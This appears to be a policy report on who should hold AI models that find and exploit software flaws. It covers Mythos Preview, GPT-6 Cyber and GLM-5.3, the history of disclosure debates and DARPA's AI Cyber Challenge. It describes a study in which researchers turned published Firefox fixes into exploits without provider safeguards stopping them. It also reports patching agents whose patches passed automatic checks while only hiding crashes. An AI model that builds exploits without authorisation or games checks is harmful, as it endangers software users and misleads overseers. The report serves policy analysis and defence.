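# Who should hold powerful cyber-capable AI models: open sharing and restricted access

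## What the dispute is about

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find vulnerabilities in software and build exploits for them with little human help. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow, and an exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of one. Both people who repair software and people who break into it want such models. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to chosen partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. AI companies, security researchers and governments have argued since then about who else should have such models.

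In late 2026, developers still differ over who should hold powerful cyber-capable models. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds flaws, builds exploits to test them and proposes fixes, to a small group of vetted customers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI says the model helped build exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, though outsiders have yet to verify the count. Meanwhile, anyone can download GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), places it alongside Mythos Preview in building exploits. Some of Z.ai's rivals now share less. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba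 withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model and that Tencent removed cyber functions from a model before releasing it.

### From discovery to installed fix

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, published by CERT/CC, a centre that helps people who find software flaws work with software makers, describes how a flaw is handled. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the software's maker, who checks the report, ranks it against others, then writes and tests a fix. The public learns of the flaw, and it stops being dangerous once whoever runs the software installs the fix. Security people call this process coordinated disclosure because the maker hears first and the public later, usually once a fix exists.

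Checking and patching reported bugs takes time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an industry convention under which the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix appears, whichever comes first. The serious bugs that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. According to the security firm VulnCheck, a maintainer must establish, among other things, whether each reported flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, and whether someone has already reported it.

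An attacker can act at almost any point along the way. Before the maker knows of the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. While the maker works on a fix in private, someone else may find the same flaw, or word of it may leak. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every extra party and every extra week. The patch gap follows, which is the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and its reaching users' machines. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug", since an attacker who reads it learns where the flaw was.

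Exploiting that last opening used to take skill and patience. Mythos Preview cut the time needed to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit from weeks to hours, according to Anthropic research covered in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). By October, this no longer required a restricted model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to compromise six successive releases of the Firefox browser, starting from fixes that Mozilla, its maker, had published but not yet shipped. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, on top of a much larger setup cost. For the most recent releases, the exploit also required a separate, unpublished flaw, and similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

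### Why defenders need exploits

Defenders are all the people who find, fix or guard against vulnerabilities with authorisation, from large vendors to volunteer maintainers. Like attackers, they need to be able to exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. Plenty of suspicious code turns out to be harmless, because an attacker cannot reach it or because some other protection stops the attack. Building an exploit is often the surest way to learn whether a flaw is serious, and a maintainer with fifty reports to review will sensibly start with the one that includes a working demonstration. Defenders can also use the exploit to check that the fix works.

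Yet exploit-building was also Anthropic's main worry. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete chain. They give this ability as a main reason for the limited rollout. A developer could train a model to find flaws and refuse to exploit them, but defenders would then lose much of their evidence about which flaws matter.

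A developer can infer little about a user's intentions from the work itself. In their experiments, Ament and colleagues did roughly what a real attacker would have done, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. A developer that wants to serve defenders and turn attackers away therefore has to ask who the user is as well as what the user wants, which turned a question about software testing into one about access.

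### One flaw, followed twice

In a hypothetical case, browsers, phone apps and the workstations where hospitals view scans all use a small software library to decode images. Two volunteers maintain it. For eleven years it has contained an unnoticed flaw that lets the sender of a malformed image run code on the machine that opens it.

Suppose only a few large firms hold the best model. One of them makes a browser that uses the library, so it scans the library's code. The model flags the flaw and builds an exploit on an isolated test machine, an engineer confirms the result, and the firm writes to the volunteers, who need two weeks to fix it. An attacker without the model would have to find the flaw by hand or with a weaker tool, and probably won't in that time. Then the volunteers publish the fix, and the browser firm updates its users within days. The workstation maker, which doesn't have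 the model and copied the library into its product years ago, learns of the flaw from the public notice and takes five months to update its product. During those months, any attacker who can read the fix, or run a model that can, has time to exploit the flaw in the workstations. If only the workstations had used the library, the firms with the model would have had little reason to scan it.

Now suppose everyone gets the model on the same day. The volunteers run it on their code, and so do the browser firm, the workstation maker, a few hundred students and a ransomware gang. If a defender finds the flaw first, the volunteers have a report and a proposed fix by evening, along with many duplicate reports to read. If the gang finds it first, it has a zero-day and can break into hospitals before anyone reports the flaw. Ninety days of secrecy is no longer realistic, since anyone else may find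 the same flaw the next day. But the workstation maker no longer has to wait for a notice. It can find the flaw in its own copy of the library, tell hospitals to block the affected files, and scan its next version before selling it.

The number of holders matters most before the fix is public, because giving the model to many holders starts a race with attackers who would otherwise be slow. It matters less afterward, because the fix points attackers to the flaw and a weaker model may be enough to exploit it. The hospitals then depend on how quickly the workstation maker and their own technicians act. Restricting access does not speed up that work unless someone with access helps those without it.

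### Five things to share

People arguing about "sharing the model" often conflate things that a developer can share separately. The most far-reaching is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Publishing them produces an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the advantages: users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or discontinue. But the developer permanently gives up control, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and nobody can monitor what happens on a private machine.

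A closed model is hosted by its developer or a licensed partner, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Under partner access, the developer selects the organisations that can use it, as in Project Glasswing. Verified access is open to anyone who passes identity and use checks. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a tiered form of verified access, with stronger vetting for more powerful or permissive capabilities.

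A harness is the software that gives a model tools, targets, checks and repeated attempts. In May Anthropic began offering qualifying customers the harness and written instructions that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview, for use with its publicly available models. The offer did not include Mythos Preview itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the fixation on closed weights draws attention away from harnesses, infrastructure and human capacity.

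People with access to a model can also share the vulnerabilities it finds, with evidence and perhaps a proposed fix, without sharing the model itself. Coordinated disclosure limits these findings to very few people at first, because a list of unfixed flaws is about as dangerous to anyone running the affected software as a model that builds exploits. Aggregate results are safer to publish. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *Schneier on Security*, calls for performance figures, such as the model's false-alarm rate, that outsiders could use to judge a developer's claims. It says this need not mean making the model widely available.

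Human know-how is the hardest of the five to hand over. Somebody has to know where to point the model and what its output means. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, used OpenAI's models to find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. The team's researchers directed the work, tested the findings on real systems and arranged the disclosure. Schneier on Security argues that engineers who know medical devices or industrial control systems can see things in them that a model's developer would miss.

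### How many hold it, and who decides

How many people should hold a capability is a separate question from who gets to choose them. A company can decide alone to give everybody a model by publishing its weights. A government can decide that very few people should have it. A public body could license a dozen holders or thousands.

The dispute over Mythos Preview shows why it helps to separate how widely access is granted from who decides. An essay for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, observes that Anthropic was in practice acting as a regulator by setting the terms of disclosure and access. But when Anthropic asked to admit more organisations, the White House opposed it on security grounds. Someone who wanted wider access would have sided with Anthropic, while someone who wanted elected officials in charge might have sided with the White House. Schneier on Security objects both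 to how few organisations were admitted and to a private company choosing them, and complains that one firm was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours markets, wants neither companies nor governments to draw up access lists. OpenAI, which was then opening its own vetting programme to all levels of government, told CNN in a story carried by Egypt Independent that it did not believe it should be the sole decider.

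### The case for each side

The case for restriction rests on differential access, the policy of shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Anthropic expects powerful models to help defenders more in the long run, because defenders can fix bugs before new code ships, but thinks attackers could gain more in the short run if developers release models carelessly. Because an attacker needs only one working exploit while defenders must repair and update everything, it makes sense to give defenders a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers can obtain its equal. It also makes sense to begin with the firms whose software billions of people use, since each fix protects everyone who relies on that software. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Too much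 caution is also easier to correct than too little, because a developer can widen access later but nobody can recall published weights.

Advocates of wide access answer that defenders are the larger army. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that they outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack. R Street Institute gives the example of a bank and a thief with the same model: the bank can scan its own source code, and a hole it closes stays closed. Attackers already have capable open-weight models and tend to avoid closed ones, where someone is watching. On this view the marginal risk of wider access, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible, is small, and restriction mostly disarms defenders who are not on the list. Saxe would open closed models to everyone, with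 monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and would have American developers release stronger open-weight models as well. (One can accept the first half of that programme and reject the second, and the two carry quite different risks.)

### Where they disagree on the facts

Much of the dispute depends on how long closed models keep their head start over open-weight ones. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes a limited "defender's window". These leads are short given the pace of disclosure, since a single 90-day disclosure period takes up three months.

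How much a head start of that length helps defenders depends on how quickly flaws are fixed. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports on an effort by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers. As of 25 October, it had 1,995 findings in 68 projects, of which 679 had a written patch and 466 had one that the maintainers had accepted. Accepted patches must still be installed. Supporters of restriction take such numbers as proof that defenders need more time before attackers catch up, while opponents conclude that defenders need more people with better tools.

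The sides also disagree about who is shut out and how much that harms them. A short list of holders protects many others outside it if most organisations are safe once their suppliers patch, but it helps much less if those organisations run unusual or home-made software. ORF Middle East, a policy institute, puts the number of approved organisations at a few hundred and adds that nobody can tell in advance whom attackers will hit next. Jaya Baloo of the security firm Aisle, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, expects the gap between well-resourced organisations and the rest to widen.

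The last question is whether access can be restricted at all. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought in June that it no longer could. The Chinese developers have since retreated from open release under the threat of an export ban, which suggests that the open release of ever stronger models is not inevitable. It is also unsettled how much harm follows when restriction fails. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. He revisited that claim on 30 October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October", and largely stood by it, though he admitted to being nervous.

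## 1990s to 2025: earlier disputes over sharing security knowledge

People argued over who should hold dangerous security knowledge long before AI models could find software flaws, and both sides of the present dispute draw on those arguments. Most of the older cases ended with wider sharing. They also differ from the present one in important ways, and each side tends to leave out the differences that weaken its case.

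### Encryption as a munition

During the Cold War the United States put encryption on its list of munitions. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. Exporters needed a licence, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell encryption to ordinary customers, but in practice the government let them export it only with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore shipped a version with weaker encryption outside the United States. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message encrypted with that version, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

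Encryption software also got past the export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. PGP's supporters printed its source code as a book, which export law did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program, and a federal court agreed that source code was protected speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls on retail products and on publicly available code.

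In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers showed that many web servers still accepted weak, export-grade keys. An attacker between a browser and a server could force the connection to use a key short enough to break.

Advocates of open models like to cite this history, and part of the comparison holds. Foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, much as anyone can now download a Chinese open-weight model, and the restriction mostly hurt ordinary users. But encryption protects whoever uses it. A criminal can hide his messages with PGP, which is a real problem for the police, but he can't use it to break into a hospital's network. A competent programmer with a textbook could also write an encryption program, whereas training a frontier model takes a data centre and a great deal of money, so a government that wants to control models has far fewer organisations to monitor.

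### Publishing flaws

The dispute over disclosure began with complaints that security flaws were being kept secret. CERT/CC opened in 1988, after a worm had disabled a good part of the early internet. It passed reports of flaws to vendors and told the public once a fix existed. Many researchers came to think that vendors failed to act on these reports because nobody outside knew of them. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people published everything they had found, often with a working exploit. They called this full disclosure. They argued that attackers might already know of a flaw, that users who knew of it could at least switch the program off and, above all, that embarrassment made vendors fix it.

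Embarrassing vendors by disclosing flaws publicly seems to have made them release patches sooner. In a 2010 analysis of vendors' patch releases, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web servers in July 2001. That autumn Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, published an essay accusing researchers of "information anarchy" for publishing instructions that worm writers could use. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. David Litchfield, who had found the flaw it used, recognised his own demonstration code in it and said he would think harder about publishing such code again. Microsoft had released fixes about a month before Code Red and six months before Slammer. Published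 exploits helped the worm writers, which is a real argument for restriction, but the worms also depended on many people not having installed the updates.

Both camps eventually settled on deadlines. CERT/CC announced in 2000 that it would publish flaws after 45 days whether or not a fix existed, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. A deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw privately while keeping the threat of publication. But as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* explains, firms that have built the vendor's code into their own products must still hurry to ship the fix. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces early that a product has a flaw, without giving details, so that these firms can plan around the deadline.

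Coordinated disclosure is a successful compromise for individual flaws, which lose most of their value to attackers once users have patched them. A model that finds flaws remains valuable however many are patched. No vendor can issue a fix for the model, and there is no natural date for ending secrecy about it.

### Tools anyone could download

Attack tools are a closer precedent, since a tool keeps working on new targets. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network for known weaknesses. Farmer lost his job over the release, and newspapers predicted a wave of break-ins that did not come. In 2003 H. D. Moore began publishing Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that users could combine with different payloads, the code that runs after an exploit succeeds. Criminals and nearly all professional network testers use it, and a generation of defenders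 learned their trade on it.

Cable and Black, in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, report a general consensus in the security community that the benefits of such tools to defenders outweigh the harm, partly because adversaries will often get hold of them anyway. Both worked at CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, but the consensus they report is professional opinion, and nobody has measured how many break-ins would have happened without Metasploit.

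Restricting sales has a mixed record. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, sold it only to customers they had checked, but criminals used cracked copies for years. In 2023 Microsoft and the tool's owner went to court to take down servers running those copies. The US National Security Agency also failed to keep an exploit called EternalBlue secret. It had held the exploit for at least five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in 2017. The WannaCry worm used it weeks later, including against British hospitals, although Microsoft had already released a fix.

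Metasploit mostly packages exploits for publicly known flaws, many of which have fixes available, so it poses little risk to defenders who keep their software updated. A cyber-capable model can produce exploits for flaws that nobody has reported, and updating software doesn't protect against those. People who cite Metasploit as proof that openness already won this argument overlook this difference.

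### Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls, added items related to intrusion software to their control list. Companies such as Italy's Hacking Team had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The new controls covered the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, because the drafters knew that a careless definition would restrict researchers.

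That wording still covered researchers, because reporting a flaw may require explaining how to get past a program's protections, and such an explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department proposed in 2015 to write the controls into American law, more than two hundred companies, researchers and others sent comments, most of them hostile. Multinationals pointed out that they might need a licence to discuss a bug with their own engineers in another country. The same year, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the cost of working out which licences it needed. Italy, meanwhile, gave Hacking Team a broad export licence under the new rules and revoked it only in 2016.

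The Commerce Department shelved its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and narrowed the control on software. The American version took effect in March 2022.

Critics of restriction cite the first half of this history, in which a rule aimed at spyware vendors restricted defenders. Supporters of rules can take encouragement from the second half, in which the members found a workable exemption by considering the purpose of an exchange as well as its content. The members took four years to agree on that exemption, and the United States took another four to implement it. AISI now measures the lead of closed models over open-weight ones in months, so if a rule on models took as long to fix, the capabilities it was meant to control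 would already have spread.

### When disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, tried to explain why sensible experts kept reaching opposite conclusions about disclosure. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) put the puzzle to the Full Disclosure mailing list: programmers believe there is no security through obscurity, soldiers believe loose lips sink ships, and disclosure cannot both help and harm security.

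Swire answered that it depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* sets out the resulting grid. When disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, the programmers are right, and Swire called this the open-source paradigm. When it helps attackers a lot and defenders little, the soldiers are right. When it helps neither much, the information may as well be in the public domain. When it helps both a great deal, the problem is hard, and Swire called this the information-sharing paradigm.

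How much attackers gain from disclosure depends largely on whether they can try again. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of the argument, Swire imagined a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit works on the first trespasser, but it stops working if attackers come repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. Computers make all of this easy. Swire described a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it for good. A burglar with one try would probably fail, but a hacker can buy or make as many copies of the program as he likes, lose eleven of them and post the twelfth way in online. Swire made an exception for surveillance, because a trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, while one who walks past a hidden camera may learn nothing.

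The image library from the hypothetical case, with its two volunteer maintainers and eleven-year-old flaw, shows how the grid works. Before a fix exists, secrecy is better. Announcing the flaw would give attackers new information but do little for defenders, since hardly anyone besides the volunteers can write the fix. Once the volunteers publish the fix, openness is better, even though the flaw is the same. Attackers can work out the flaw by reading the fix, so publicizing it widely gives them little extra, but it greatly helps the maker of hospital workstations, who copied the library years ago and has forgotten about it.

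Swire's model has weaknesses. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) is full of praise but calls the model semi-mathematical because its variables are set to "high" or "low" rather than to numbers. Aitel (2004), who ran a company that sold exploits to security testers, rejected the comparison with physical defence altogether. He wrote that you know whether someone stole your chair today, but you may not know whether someone broke into your computer. In another message, he objected that an attacker can run any program as often as he needs to. Swire replied that this is not true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it.

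That exchange anticipates the difference between closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, as with Swire's camera, and block an attacker after a few attempts to get past its safeguards. An attacker with an open-weight model can keep trying on his own computer without being watched or blocked by the developer.

The capability itself falls in a difficult part of the grid, where sharing greatly helps both attackers and defenders. Swire's finished article suggests how to assess such cases. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, secrecy suits a military setting because soldiers can authenticate their own side and order it to put a defence in place. Disclosure works better when there are many third-party users, and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or give them orders. Most of the world's software users are in the second situation. Verified access is meant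 to provide the missing authentication, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to order users to put a defence in place.

The grid also leaves out luck. Suppose ninety-nine defenders and one equally skilled attacker search the same program. The attacker has a one in a hundred chance of being first to find any given flaw. If the program contains a hundred flaws, he has about a 63 per cent chance of being first to find at least one, which may be all he needs. Adding defenders would lower that chance, but never to zero.

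### From GPT-2 to open weights

AI developers first tried withholding a model to prevent misuse in February 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text in fluent English, but published only its smallest version for fear that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it let several universities study them. By August, two graduate students at Brown University had built and published a full-sized copy using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

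The harmless outcome of GPT-2's staged release is poor evidence that the fears were silly or that a slow release is prudent, though people have cited it for both. The full model had little power to do harm and could not have written a working exploit, so a sudden release would probably have been just as uneventful. The lasting results were the procedure of releasing a model in stages and watching for harm in between, and the discovery that someone else could copy the model within six months.

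By 2023 open-weight models were much better, and Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because a developer cannot undo the release. They also doubted that the practices of open-source software carry over to AI models. When outsiders find a bug in open code, someone can usually fix it for everyone, but discovering that a published model can do something harmful doesn't remove that ability from the copies people already have. They thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers deeper access to closed models, and that governments should step in when the stakes were high enough.

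Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that such warnings rarely compared open models with what attackers already had. What matters is the marginal risk. They proposed six steps for estimating it and worked through the case of an attacker who uses an open model to find vulnerabilities automatically:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it is an attacker searching software for flaws to exploit.
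2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders ran the same fuzzers on their own code and paid outsiders for reports.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and with older tools. The paper knew of no attacker who had successfully automated the search with one.
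5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is added. Defenders could use models too, and could scan code before shipping it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that defenders will take up the new tools as fast as attackers do.

They judged that open models posed little marginal cyber risk at the time and that several defences were available. They were more critical on faked intimate images, a problem open models had already made considerably worse, so the framework did not always favour open models.

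The framework's verdict on cyber risk is out of date as a judgement of what models can do. Its answer at the fourth step was fair in early 2024, but it does not hold for an open-weight model that builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The steps themselves have held up better, and Lambert's argument about a hypothetical open release of Mythos Preview in effect works through them roughly, using newer facts. The framework's one structural weakness is that it requires evidence of added harm, which can only come from tests and forecasts before a model's weights are published. Evidence from real attacks would come only after the release, which can't be reversed.

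The US government took up the idea of marginal risk in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights then nor permanently ruling out restrictions. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and be ready to act. CISA had given the NTIA similar advice. Cable and Black describe how CISA separated harms that the person running a model intends, such as a cyberattack, from those the person wants to avoid, such as a security hole in a model installed at a power company. They accepted that people who intend harm will get around many of a model's protections, and concluded that the best defense against AI-assisted attacks was software designed to prevent common kinds of flaws. That is still good advice, but it helps new software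 much more than the decades of old code that hospitals and factories already run.

### Differential access

By 2025 some policy researchers had moved from asking whether to publish a model to asking who should get it first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy written with support from AISI, is the fullest statement of this policy, known as differential access. It argues that developers tend to decide on access by looking at what a bad user might do, and seldom check which defenders could make good use of the capability. It offers developers three approaches, with no sharp boundaries between them.

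Under the Promote Access approach, a developer spreads the capability as widely as possible, by publishing the weights if necessary, and may give money or early access to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. This suits models of modest ability, or cases where open models can already do the same. Manage Access suits models in the middle range. The developer checks who its users are and sorts them into tiers. A maker of a major operating system might get the full model with almost no safeguards, a vetted independent researcher might get help with demonstration exploits but not with planning a campaign against a target, and everyone else would get a version that refuses both.

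Deny by Default is for extreme cases, such as a model that gives a small criminal group the abilities of a state, or one that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that coordinated disclosure no longer works. Only a few defenders get access. Even then, the developer should find ways to help other defenders, for instance by running the model in-house and telling vendors what it finds. Project Glasswing came close to this description a year later.

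To choose between the approaches, a developer rates the model's cyber skill on a seven-point scale, from none to that of a well-resourced state. The model's highest score in any area becomes its rating, so a model with a 2 in one skill and a 5 in another is rated 5. The developer then rates possible recipients by how much depends on them and by how securely they could use the model. These two ratings can conflict. A rural water utility, for example, matters a great deal to its customers but may have nobody who could run such a model safely. The paper's solution is to give access to the firms that supply and protect the utility. This is sensible if such firms exist and the utility can pay them.

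The paper describes several risks of restricting access. Tight restriction creates what it calls an "offensive overhang", in which defenders without the model fall behind and are less prepared when an adversary steals it or builds its own. Defenders who are given access become targets themselves. Tiers may widen the gap between rich and poor organisations and invite competition lawsuits. A developer that monitors its users closely may lose them to a rival that promises more privacy. The security community has valued openness for decades and may refuse to cooperate. The policy needs a concrete account of which attacks it would prevent, and according to the paper nobody had worked one out in enough detail to say how much restriction was justified. The paper also notes that some problems can be solved without AI, and that many organisations would gain more from requiring a second proof of identity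 at login.

When it was published, the paper treated Deny by Default as largely hypothetical, on the grounds that the models then in use did not yet pose widespread threats. Less than a year later, developers had to apply the paper's ideas even though the threat models had still not been written.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a large experiment in the opposite policy that same summer. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and tested whether machines could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. A member of the Open Source Security Foundation wrote that teams had to release their systems under an open-source licence to compete in the final or accept prize money (Openwall, 2024).

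Each team built what DARPA called a cyber reasoning system, in effect a harness that joined language models to older tools such as fuzzers. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final from its records and the teams' code. Some of these researchers are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. The systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 tasks from real projects. The organisers had planted flaws in most of them. No one could intervene while the systems ran. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. A patch earned three times as many points as an input that proved the flaw existed, because a patch is more useful to a maintainer.

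The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That is 86 and 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per task, which its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines as the cost of any one scored success. Even judging a bug report correctly counted as a success. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws patched, but this overstates the cost of running one system because the teams often solved the same problems.

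Zhang and colleagues qualified the results by reporting that an ordinary fuzzer, given good conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws by itself. The systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, often because their language models worked out what a complicated file format required. Team Atlanta won partly because its system kept running while those of close rivals stopped producing output halfway through. Patching was the weak point. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents the same flaws, and inspection showed that between 38 and 46 per cent of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause. Among the finalists, the share of accurate patches ranged from 100 per cent for one cautious team down to 23 per cent.

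The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25. Woeste says in *Hack to the Future* that engineers hired to check the findings reproduced 27. The total depends on which bugs are included. Some of the 27 were genuine bugs but not security problems under the project's own rules. One document-handling library, for example, warns its users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so making it fail does not demonstrate a security flaw. Maintainers had fixed others among the 27 in the meantime.

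The teams released the harness, but the commercial models inside it stayed with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had supported the contest. Only one team used an open model that it had trained further. In 2025, an attacker who downloaded a winning system therefore still needed a capable model to run it, and the best ones were available only through companies that could refuse access. This made open release less risky than it would have been with the weights included. Capable open-weight models have since weakened this safeguard.

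Defenders have benefited from the release. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste credits one team's system, FuzzingBrain, with finding 62 vulnerabilities across 26 projects, and says maintainers had confirmed 43 of the vulnerabilities and patched 36. The finalists also say that their tools cost far less to run than the big companies' models, though they have an interest in saying so.

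Small users have found the systems harder to adopt. Zhang and colleagues note that the systems were built for clusters of rented machines and hundreds of dollars per task, while a volunteer maintainer needs something that runs on one computer at almost no cost. There are also obstacles besides money. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some firms did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and some wanted it but could not get permission.

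## April to June 2026: Mythos Preview goes to chosen partners

Anthropic was one of the companies whose models had powered the finalists' harnesses in DARPA's final. Eight months later, on 7 April 2026, it announced Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous to sell to its ordinary customers.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another, a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a video library that many other programs use, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

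The bigger change was in exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best. The researchers gave each model flaws from the part of Firefox that runs scripts on web pages, and tested it against that part alone, which is much easier to exploit than a whole browser. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, the models attacked about a thousand open-source projects at some 7,000 points, and the researchers graded the worst crash from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached grade three once. Mythos Preview reached grade five, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

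Using the model took little skill or money. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps customers apart on shared cloud machines, but could not build a working exploit for it. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit too.

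### What outsiders could check

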